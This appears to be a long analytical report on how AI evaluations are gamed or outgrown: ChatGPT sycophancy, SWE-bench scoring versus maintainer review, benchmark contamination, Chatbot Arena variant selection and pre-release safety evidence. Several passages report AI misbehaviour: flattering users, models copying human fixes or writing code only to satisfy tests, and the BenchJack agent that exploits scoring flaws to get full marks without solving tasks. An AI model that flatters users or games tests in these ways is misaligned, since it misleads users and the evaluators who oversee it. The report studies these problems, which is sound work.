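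Nobody was forced to keep the arrangement, so it should not have lasted, and OpenAI withdrew HH within days of the first complaints. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company went back to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly acknowledged that the last couple of updates were too flattering. GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. A milder form of the problem therefore remained in ChatGPT after the company had recognised it, and GPT-4o stayed the default model until August.

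### New launch rules and sycophancy tests

On 2 May OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality. It said it would do this based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and give some volunteers early access to new models.

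OpenAI's promise does not give the testers a firm veto, because OpenAI did not specify how serious an objection must be or who decides. In July, Georgetown Law asked who had authorised the April update and what score a model needed for release. It noted that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for outsiders to verify them.

The sycophancy test appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default in August. On a fixed set of conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons at length 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

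OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, which makes the improvement on the fixed conversations hard to interpret. The A/B figures are better evidence because they come from a random sample of real answers, though OpenAI called them preliminary and did not say who or what judged the answers. A team of psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it could miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

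A low average can hide high rates on particular subjects. In a 2026 study quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

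Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI made it friendlier. OpenAI promised touches such as "Good question" and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to a notice quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's forum. It was now checking for sycophancy when it changed the model's personality, which it had not done in April. But the pressure to attract users continued. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and an attached memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

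That month OpenAI also updated GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, so their judgement, a costly signal, directly shaped the model's behaviour. OpenAI reported in an addendum to the system card that the work had led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards.

Some tests of behaviour can now block a model's deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that the model had to pass before the company made it widely available to its own staff as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced these evaluations because of the model's ability to hack and to act on its own, so they do not show that a tester's complaint about flattery would stop a release.

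OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a closer parallel to April 2025. The new ChatGPT model did somewhat worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations that test for emotional reliance on the chatbot, but trials with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses. The decline in the simulated tests was not statistically significant, so the case for delay was weaker than it had been for HH. OpenAI released the model and said that after launch it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

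## Unit tests and maintainer review in coding benchmarks

In April 2025 OpenAI could not tell how much of its users' approval was for flattery. Researchers have measured a comparable gap in coding, between patches that pass automatic tests and those that experienced programmers would accept. The tests come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that AI developers routinely cited in their announcements from its release in August 2024 until early 2026.

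### How the benchmark scores a patch

Open-source projects publish their code and keep a list of issues, where users report bugs. Someone who fixes a bug submits a patch, a set of changes to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version. SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of issues that twelve Python projects had already resolved by merging a patch. A model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own patch.

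Two sets of unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of behaviour, then determine the score. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass after the patch, which checks that nothing else has broken. The model has no access to either set. The patch scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair because the issue was too vague to act on or the tests required something that wasn't in it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a cleaned-up version. Three expert engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. That took about ten expert reviews for each task kept, but afterwards anyone could score a model for the price of the computing.

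Most of the 500 bugs are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the engineers judged an experienced colleague could fix 39% of them in under 15 minutes and another 52% in under an hour. Nearly half of the 500 come from Django, a web framework.

Giving every patch that passes the unit tests a score of 1 is like accepting good and debased coins at the same face value. A clear five-line patch scores the same as a fifty-line patch that ignores the project's conventions and breaks something no test covers, although a maintainer would merge the first and send back the second.

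Developers could also raise a score without improving the model. Brand and Denain report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold, the software through which a model opens files and runs commands. Developers did not all use the same tasks, either. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Omitting tasks probably mattered less than the scaffold, since leaving out 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's score by only a tenth of a point.

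### What the maintainers accepted

The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the twelve projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 issues. By METR's breakdown, 265 of these had passed the tests, and the rest appear to be failed patches included as a side check. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch.

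The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though on average they rated them 90% of the way to being mergeable. Reviewers differ about finishing touches, so METR divides every acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%.

After this adjustment, acceptance of AI patches was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR makes no comparison with money, but the two gaps together yield an exchange rate. They imply that of every 100 AI patches, about 57.6 passed the tests and the maintainers accepted 22.7, which the adjustment raises to 33.4. In the maintainers' judgement, a passing AI patch was therefore worth

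33.4 / 57.6 = 0.58

of a human patch, while the benchmark counted it as 1. That is close to the bad shilling in the baker's example, which contained 6 grams of silver instead of 10.

The standard error does not include uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that it exists. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores still fell by roughly half, so maintainers' fussiness about details cannot explain the gap.

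### Is the gap growing?

METR found that the automatic scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted acceptance rate, but calls this weak evidence. The difference has a standard error of 5.5, so it is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. The trend is based on only five models, and the result changes with the choice of models and projects.

| Patches compared | Average gap, in points (standard error) | Growth of the gap per year (standard error) |
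|---|---|---|
| All | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

Even if the gap did widen, that would not mean the tests had become a worse guide to maintainers' decisions. The oldest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed the tests on about 32% of the issues, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on about 66%. If each model's score under maintainer review had been 58% of its test score, the gap would have grown from 13 points to 28 in the roughly 15 months between their releases, slightly faster than METR measured. METR's data are therefore compatible with a constant exchange rate between test passes and maintainer approval, while the number of passing patches rose.

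### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not properly fix the bug, or broke other code, even though they passed every test. Better tests could have caught these faults. Other patches worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards, which unit tests do not measure.

The reasons maintainers rejected patches varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more passing patches that had not solved the problem. More of Claude Opus 4's rejected patches were rejected only for poor style. GPT-5 had 61 patches that passed the tests, close to Claude Opus 4's 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 63, but METR judged its code quality substantially weaker, a difference the benchmark scores did not show.

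METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after a maintainer's comments, and better prompting might have solved many of the style problems. The review also differed from normal practice because the issues were old, the maintainers could not run their projects' usual automatic checks, and they might have recognised a human patch that their project had merged. However, METR favoured the models by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which contributors normally have to supply.

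The models are also old. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, so the figure of 0.58 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes a co-author, Joel Becker, as saying that even tenfold gaps close quickly when AI capabilities double every three to six months.

His remark fits another of METR's estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests half the time on bugs that take a person about 50 minutes to fix, but it satisfied maintainers half the time only on bugs that take about 8 minutes. At the pace of improvement Becker gives, models would need between 8 and 16 months to get from 8 minutes to 50. But their test results would also improve over those months, so a newer model could satisfy maintainers on 50-minute bugs and still have a benchmark score that overstates its ability.

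### Did the tests displace the maintainers?

AI developers published the automatic score. OpenAI calls it a standard metric in announcements of leading models, and Epoch AI ran the benchmark independently. METR, an outside group, measured the maintainers' acceptance rates, having previously tried the comparison on 18 tasks with its own staff as reviewers. Announcements do not seem to have regularly included maintainer review before SWE-bench Verified appeared, so there was no published alternative for the tests to displace.

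What happened inside the companies is harder to establish. Baack et al. (2026) point out that companies choose which benchmarks to include in announcements, and that these are unlikely to match the full set of evaluations they run. A developer could have paid programmers to review thousands of patches without reporting it.

In METR's results, the number of passing patches rose by only three between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the main improvement was in code quality, which the benchmark does not reward. Anthropic may have trained for quality directly, or it may have been a by-product of other training, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows when work on one task helps with another. Either way, code quality did not suffer the neglect that the fixed-weight model predicts. GPT-5's weaker code fits the prediction better, but one model is weak evidence.

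The cost difference is large enough to tempt a developer to use unit tests instead of maintainer review. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus for reviews that their peers rated highly, but published neither the rate nor the average time per patch. If each review took half an hour, reviewing one model's 500 patches would take 250 hours, and the developer would have to pay for another round of reviews with every new version. A project also has few maintainers, and their time is already in demand.

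The benchmark fits Gresham's law only partly. Passing the unit tests was treated as equal to passing maintainer review, although it was worth less, but there is no good evidence that the tests displaced the review. Engineers had used their expert judgement to select the 500 tasks and approve the tests, which the software then applied.

### OpenAI abandons the benchmark

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons.

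One problem was the quality of the tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Brand and Denain had estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% the year before. In one task, the tests imported a function by a name that the issue never mentioned, so a correct patch that used any other name would fail.

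OpenAI found tests that reject good patches, while METR measured the opposite error, in which patches pass the tests but maintainers reject them. METR had assumed that the first error was negligible after its maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch on only one of 27 issues. If OpenAI's audit is right, some of the patches METR counted as failures may have been acceptable, and the true gap may be somewhat smaller than 24 points.

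OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or the answers during training. The twelve projects are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the issue did not mention, and the model's written reasoning included the version of Django that introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about the benchmark, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks.

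OpenAI had a commercial interest in criticizing the benchmark, since Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. But OpenAI's evidence also counted against its own models, and later scores support its case. A co-creator of SWE-bench wrote on Hacker News that Anthropic had reached 93.9% by late April 2026, which leaves about 30 tasks unsolved. If OpenAI was right about the 82 tasks it called flawed, the model must have passed at least 50 of them. The model may have remembered the answers or guessed what the tests required, or OpenAI may have judged some of the tasks too harshly. Memorization would be the most damaging explanation, because the score would then measure exposure to the benchmark as well as skill.

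OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that Scale AI had built in a similar way. It has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes other developers switching to it, and CAIS began tracking the benchmark on its public dashboard.

The best models' scores on the replacement rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI also audited that benchmark. Software flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark, while a parallel review by AI agents under human supervision found 200. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. Most of the faults again penalised correct work, but the engineers found that on 9.4%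 of the tasks the main problem was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

These audits make the automatic score look less cheap. Selecting SWE-bench Verified took about 5,100 individual expert reviews, auditing part of it took at least 828 more, and auditing SWE-bench Pro took about 1,430. The cost per patch remains low because the same tests serve every model, but someone has to keep paying experts to check how far the score can be trusted.

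Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" but gives no reason beside the label. No law required anyone to take the scores at face value, so users who learned how reliable they were could reject them, as Californians refused the poorer private coins.

### Perfect scores with nothing solved

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, built BenchJack, an automated agent that searches a benchmark's code for weaknesses and writes a program to exploit them. They applied it to ten benchmarks for AI agents, covering software engineering, web browsing and other computer work. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten, including SWE-bench Verified, without solving a single task.

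To keep the results realistic, the researchers required BenchJack to run each benchmark in the official way and limited its programs to information and actions available to a model during the test. BenchJack found 219 flaws. In some benchmarks, the scoring software relied on results that the model could tamper with, and in others the model could access the answers.

BenchJack's programs are like forged coins, whereas METR's rejected patches are like underweight ones, since most of them at least attempted the task. BenchJack's programs got full marks without doing the task. As with Kleinberg and Raghavan's cheating student, changing the scoring weights would not help, so the benchmark's designers have to repair the test itself. Wang and colleagues showed that this is often possible. On four benchmarks whose basic design was sound, repeated rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of exploitable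 tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%.

The audit showed what a determined attacker could do but did not measure how often published scores rest on cheating. Wang and colleagues cite one real case, the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the human fix from the project's records. Evaluators at NIST, the American standards agency, also caught models looking up later versions of the code and writing code that served only to satisfy the tests. Epoch AI guards against some of this by cutting off internet access and deleting each project's later history before a test.

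A maintainer would probably reject such a patch immediately because it would contain no plausible fix. Human review is therefore most useful when a model has learned to exploit the tests, and reviewing a small random sample of patches might be enough to expose the problem.

### Costlier replacements

By September 2026, OpenAI's main announcement of a new model no longer included SWE-bench. The coding results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* come from newer benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE and FrontierCode. FrontierCode is the closest to what METR measured, because it tests whether a maintainer would merge the patch.

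Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released the FrontierCode benchmark in June. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for it from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). That is at least 6,000 hours of work, compared with about 5,100 shorter reviews for SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. The maintainers spent part of this time testing the grading. For each task, the maintainer had to try to get full marks with a deliberately bad solution, then write a good but unusual one to see whether the grading wrongly rejected it.

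No maintainer reads the models' patches, however. Unit tests check whether the code works, other software checks whether the patch changed more than it needed to, and a language model grades style against the maintainers' written criteria. The maintainers' judgement takes many hours to obtain, but it can then be reused with little effort. If Cognition tested 20 models with five attempts at each task, the 6,000 hours would come to 24 minutes per patch, and each additional model would lower that figure.

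FrontierCode also distinguishes between patches that unit tests would score the same. The maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. If it passes them all, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. One task asks for a new function to print warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The result on the screen was the same, but the patch would cause trouble if someone later changed where warnings go, so it failed a blocker. The tests in SWE-bench Verified probably wouldn't detect the difference.

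When FrontierCode was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.5% on the full set of a revised version, just behind Claude Fable 5 at 64.9%. OpenAI had given its model a message that asked for "clean, mergeable code" and warned against unrelated changes. OpenAI says the message resembles one in its own coding product and that it did not tune the wording for the benchmark. Models can evidently respond to a request for quality, which supports METR's caveat about prompting, so part of a FrontierCode score may depend on whether the prompt includes such a request.

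FrontierCode also has a credibility problem. Lu and colleagues report that its rate of false passes is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's, but that figure comes from the benchmark's maker, Cognition, which has a product to sell. Cognition does not plan to publish the tasks, so that models cannot learn them in training, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to audit them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" in its catalogue entry, *FrontierCode 1.1*.

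## Chatbot Arena and the choice of which scores to publish

Outsiders judge a new AI model largely by the scores its developer publishes. The developer chooses which scores to publish, as a debtor chooses which coins to hand over, and customers, investors and journalists decide whether to take those scores at face value. In 2024 and 2025, one of the scores developers most wanted to publish came from Chatbot Arena, a free website where the public compares models. University researchers launched it in 2023, and its operators later renamed themselves LMArena and then Arena.

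### How votes become a ranking

A visitor types a question and sees answers from two models, labelled A and B. They can continue the conversation for as long as they like before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site chooses the models and reveals their names only after the vote (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026), so a model's reputation can't sway the voter.

A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength *β*. The difference between two strengths determines how likely one model is to beat the other, by the same formula that reward models use to predict a rater's choice. Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them into scores:

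score = 1,000 + (400 / ln 10) × *β*.

A model with a lead of 100 points should win about 64% of its contests, and one with a lead of 10 points about 51%. The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

Chance affects every score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) calculate that the standard error for evenly matched models is about 347/√*n* points after *n* votes. After 3,000 votes it is 6.3 points, so the true score could easily be 12 points higher or lower than the measured one.

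### The best of several scores

Suppose a developer enters the same model twice under different code names. Its true score is 1,300, and each copy is equally likely to score 1,294 or 1,306. A single entry would score 1,300 on average. If the developer publishes only the higher result, it will be 1,306 unless both copies are unlucky, which happens one time in four. The average published score is then

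¾ × 1,306 + ¼ × 1,294 = 1,303.

Every vote was honest and the model is no better, but its score has gained three points.

Real measurement errors follow a bell curve, and the gain grows with the number of copies. The second column of the table shows the average gain with 3,000 votes per copy. The other two columns are for the case where the variants' true scores differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

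| Variants tested | Identical variants: gain, all luck | Differing variants: total gain | Part of that total due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 11.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 32.3 | 3.0 |
| 27 | 12.7 | 41.9 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 14.3 | 47.2 | 4.3 |

A developer that entered 27 identical copies of a model would publish a score of about 1,313, and would usually outrank a rival that entered a single copy of a model whose true score was 1,305. When the variants differ, most of the gain reflects voters' real preference for the chosen variant.

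### Private tests on the Arena

Singh and colleagues found that some developers were testing many variants in this way. Between January and March 2025, they collected 5,864 contests from the site and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 unreleased models to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon, and found none from a university laboratory. These counts are approximate because a model's answer can be wrong. Developers saw the results privately and could withdraw any variant without publishing its score.

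Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which has models on the site. They disclose this and say the study grew out of Cohere's experience there.

They also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models from other companies or laboratories in between. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the test gives no evidence of a real difference. That is true, but because the copies were identical, chance alone put one of them above those four models and the other below.

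The two sides also disagreed about how much private testing can raise a score. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants added about 50 points. LMArena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note, argues that the simulation confuses choosing a better variant with choosing a lucky one.

The table suggests that both figures are plausible but measure different gains. LMArena's 11 points is close to the gain from luck among identical variants, and the 50 points is closer to the total gain among variants that differ. LMArena also says that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But "best" here means most liked by Arena voters, and a reader may want something else from a model.

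LMArena also points out that the effect of luck on a released model's score shrinks as the model collects new votes. If luck inflates the score of the best of 27 identical copies by 12.7 points after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 would cut the excess to about 6.3, assuming the site pools old votes with new, but by then the developer has already announced the higher score.

### Who gets the data

Some developers also got far more data from the site than others. A company that runs its own model receives every question visitors ask it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, shared 29.7%. LMArena replied that the true share for open models was 40.9%. Most of the gap arises because the paper counts 41 fully open-source models separately. Adding their 8.9% brings its figure to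 38.6%.

Testing more variants also lets a company collect more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Past prompts are useful because some come up again. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January.

To estimate the value of the Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only how much of the training mix came from the Arena. They then used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site. They also tested the versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

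| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena. LMArena objects that the experiment does not measure scores on the Arena itself, because ArenaHard uses an automated judge. ArenaHard's rankings have matched the Arena's closely, but that might not hold for a model trained on Arena data. The flat MMLU scores are weak evidence that the gains are limited to the Arena, since a model can get better at answering people's questions without learning more facts. A blind comparison by people who don't use the Arena would have been a better check.

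### Llama 4

Meta went further than selective publication when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. It announced that an "experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick, had scored 1,417 on the Arena. The abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* says the developer with 27 private variants then published a model that ranked second.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the standard version of Maverick, a different model, ranked 32nd on 12 April, but warns that the differences between scores were often small. Luck is unlikely to explain such a fall, since choosing the best score from 27 identical copies would add only about 13 points, and the 17 points between Cohere's two copies spanned just four models. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the Arena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it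 had customised the experimental version to appeal to voters.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. Meta's conduct resembles showing a shopkeeper a good coin and then paying with a different one, which Gresham's law does not describe.

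Arena's rules now address this kind of switch. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer can have a model's score listed on the leaderboard shortly before its official release, but must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can be tested again. Any score based on pre-release votes is preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

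Arena also publishes a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, though the site listed only 47 as retired.

But developers can still test several variants privately. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants a developer can test at a time, for example to three. Neither the 2026 rules nor a later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, includes either requirement.

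### Why easy tests remain popular

Human judgement is usually expensive to collect, but the Arena's visitors provide it for free. Singh and colleagues say the site became popular partly because multiple-choice tests failed to reflect how people use chatbots. Here a better measure drew use away from worse ones, as reliable coins did in foreign trade.

Cost seems to matter more in other kinds of testing. In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter notes that many researchers test coding models on HumanEval, a simple set of programming problems, because SWE-bench is complex and expensive to run. He says researchers often prefer cheap and easy evaluations even when these are poor predictors of usefulness, but he gives no figures for how common this is.

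Reiter also describes how people can neglect a quality because they have no cheap test for it. He works on AI that supports patients, and has often seen language models write things that upset them. He tried and failed to get support for developing benchmarks of emotional sensitivity. Without a benchmark, people treat the quality as less important, and then see less reason to pay for a benchmark.

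In a later post, *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, Reiter recommends measuring what happens when people use a model in their work, for example whether programmers become more productive. He says such experiments are very rare.

### The cost of harder questions

Mark Esposito and Liu Zhang's *The Benchmark Ceiling* offers a formal explanation of why good tests are scarce. In their model, a question's power to distinguish between the best AI models is

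*φ*(*θ* − *c*) × (1 − *z*),

where *θ* is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models, and *z* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far developers or their models can predict the question. The function *φ* is highest when difficulty equals ability, so a question can be too hard to tell models apart as well as too easy.

New questions therefore have to get harder as models improve, and Esposito and Zhang assume that each step in difficulty costs more than the last. For example, if the cost of a question rises with the square of its difficulty, a question twice as hard costs four times as much.

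Their evidence comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI. Its data covers more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who generally earned more per hour from this work than from their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest.

This suggests that harder tasks cost more per hour, but comparing the hardest and easiest quarters cannot show that costs rise at an increasing rate. The data also comes from a firm that supplies expert labour and would benefit if buyers thought experts were scarce. The number of hours worked may contribute more to the cost than hourly pay, as it probably did for FrontierCode.

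Esposito and Zhang's other main result is that the producer of a good public test spends less on it than would be best for society. Regulators, customers and rival developers can all use the test without paying for it, so the producer receives only a share *α* of the benefit. The best level of spending for society is where another dollar adds a dollar of total benefit, but the producer stops earlier, when another dollar brings it only a dollar in return.

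Suppose that spending *I* million dollars on a test creates benefits worth 20√*I* million. The benefit minus the cost is greatest at 100 million. A producer that receives half the benefit would maximise

10√*I* − *I*,

and so would spend only 25 million.

This is an ordinary public goods problem, and explaining it does not require Gresham's law. Valid tests could be scarce even if every reader knew exactly how far to trust each score.

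### Secret tests chosen at random

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, look for a way to get more out of a limited set of tests. In their model, the test maker first announces how it will choose tasks. The developer then trains an AI model, and finally the test maker draws the tasks and publishes the score.

If the tasks are fixed and public, the developer has no reason to train for anything else. But if the test maker draws one task at random from a secret collection, the developer does best by preparing for everything it thinks might come up, which could include tasks the test maker doesn't know about. For instance, a developer might train a medical model to recognise a rare drug interaction because it wrongly assumes the test maker has thought of it.

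This works less well when the test maker uses the same collection repeatedly, because each test reveals some of the tasks. Truong and colleagues show, under certain assumptions about what the developer believes, that after *m* draws the loss to society is at most

4*B* × *m* / (*m* + *n*),

where *n* is the number of tasks that exist and *B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task. Using more tasks in each round makes the scores more reliable but reveals the collection sooner. The next table supposes that there are 100 tasks, all known to the test maker, and that a model's scores on them have a standard deviation of 20 points.

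| Tasks in each round | Standard error of the score | Rounds until the guarantee is empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 34 |
| 5 | 8.8 points | 7 |
| 20 | 4.0 points | 2 |

The loss is an average over tasks, so it can never exceed *B*. Once *m* is more than a third of *n*, the formula gives a limit above *B*, and the guarantee adds no information. Truong and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that the loss approaches 4*B*. An upper limit also cannot prove that the loss grows, though developers would plausibly specialise as they learned what to expect. As a remedy, Truong and colleagues propose to keep adding new tasks, using outside feedback to find out what the test has missed.

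The Arena has some of the advantages of a secret test, since nobody knows what the next visitor will ask. But a developer with many models on the site sees enough questions to learn what kind to expect. Random tasks also don't prevent selective publication. Truong and colleagues assume that the test maker always publishes the score, but on the Arena a developer can withdraw an unreleased model that does badly.

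### Nobody has to accept a score

As with SWE-bench, customers are free to discount a published Arena score or to try the model on their own work.

Developers seem to lose little by publishing flattering results. Reiter writes that companies' valuations rise when they report good scores and do not fall when academics question those scores. In *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, he adds that a high rank is worth real money from investors. He gives no figures for either claim.

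Llama 4 is a partial exception, since LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "lost confidence in everyone who was involved". But that was a penalty for misleading people about a score. Selgin's version of Gresham's law requires a penalty for refusing to treat good and bad money as equal, and no comparable penalty exists here.

Rolnick and Weber's account, in which people ignore a premium only when calculating it is too much trouble, fits better. Someone choosing a chatbot for personal use has little reason to work out how much of a 13-point lead is luck, but a bank about to spend millions on a model does, and it can test the candidates on its own documents. If this account is right, published rankings should influence small buyers more than large ones.

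Readers also lacked information, so convenience cannot be the whole explanation. LMArena says its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but the leaderboard did not show how many variants each developer had tried. A score of 1,313 from the best of 27 variants looked the same as 1,313 from a single entry, so even a careful reader had to treat them alike. Singh and colleagues recommend that developers disclose the number of variants they tested, which would let readers estimate how much to discount a score.

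## Safety evidence before a model's release

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, or do serious harm while working unsupervised. Leading developers publish their own rules, called safety frameworks, about which dangers call for which precautions. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, commits the company to test its models against thresholds for catastrophic risk, but deciding whether a model has crossed one takes judgement. There is no fixed exchange rate between an expert's opinion and a score on a thousand questions, so the people deciding can give costly evidence as much weight as they think it deserves. Such evidence should therefore be less easily displaced here than in a training reward.

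### What the evidence costs

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, reports three kinds of evidence about biological weapons. In automated tests, the model answers fixed questions. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and rate what they get. In an uplift trial, some people attempt a task with the model's help while a control group attempts it without that help.

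| Evidence | What it requires | Result for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Computing time, once someone has written the questions | Long virology tasks: models old and new scored 0.79 to 1.00 |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists' working hours | Median rating of 2 out of 4 for the help it gave; no expert chose the highest rating |
| Uplift trial | Participants, a control group and graders | 4.3 critical failures on average, against 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 |

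The long virology tasks could barely distinguish one model from another. In the trial, people made about a third fewer critical failures with the new model than with one released two months earlier. Some automated tests still allowed for higher scores, though, including another virology test on which the models scored between 0.40 and 0.57.

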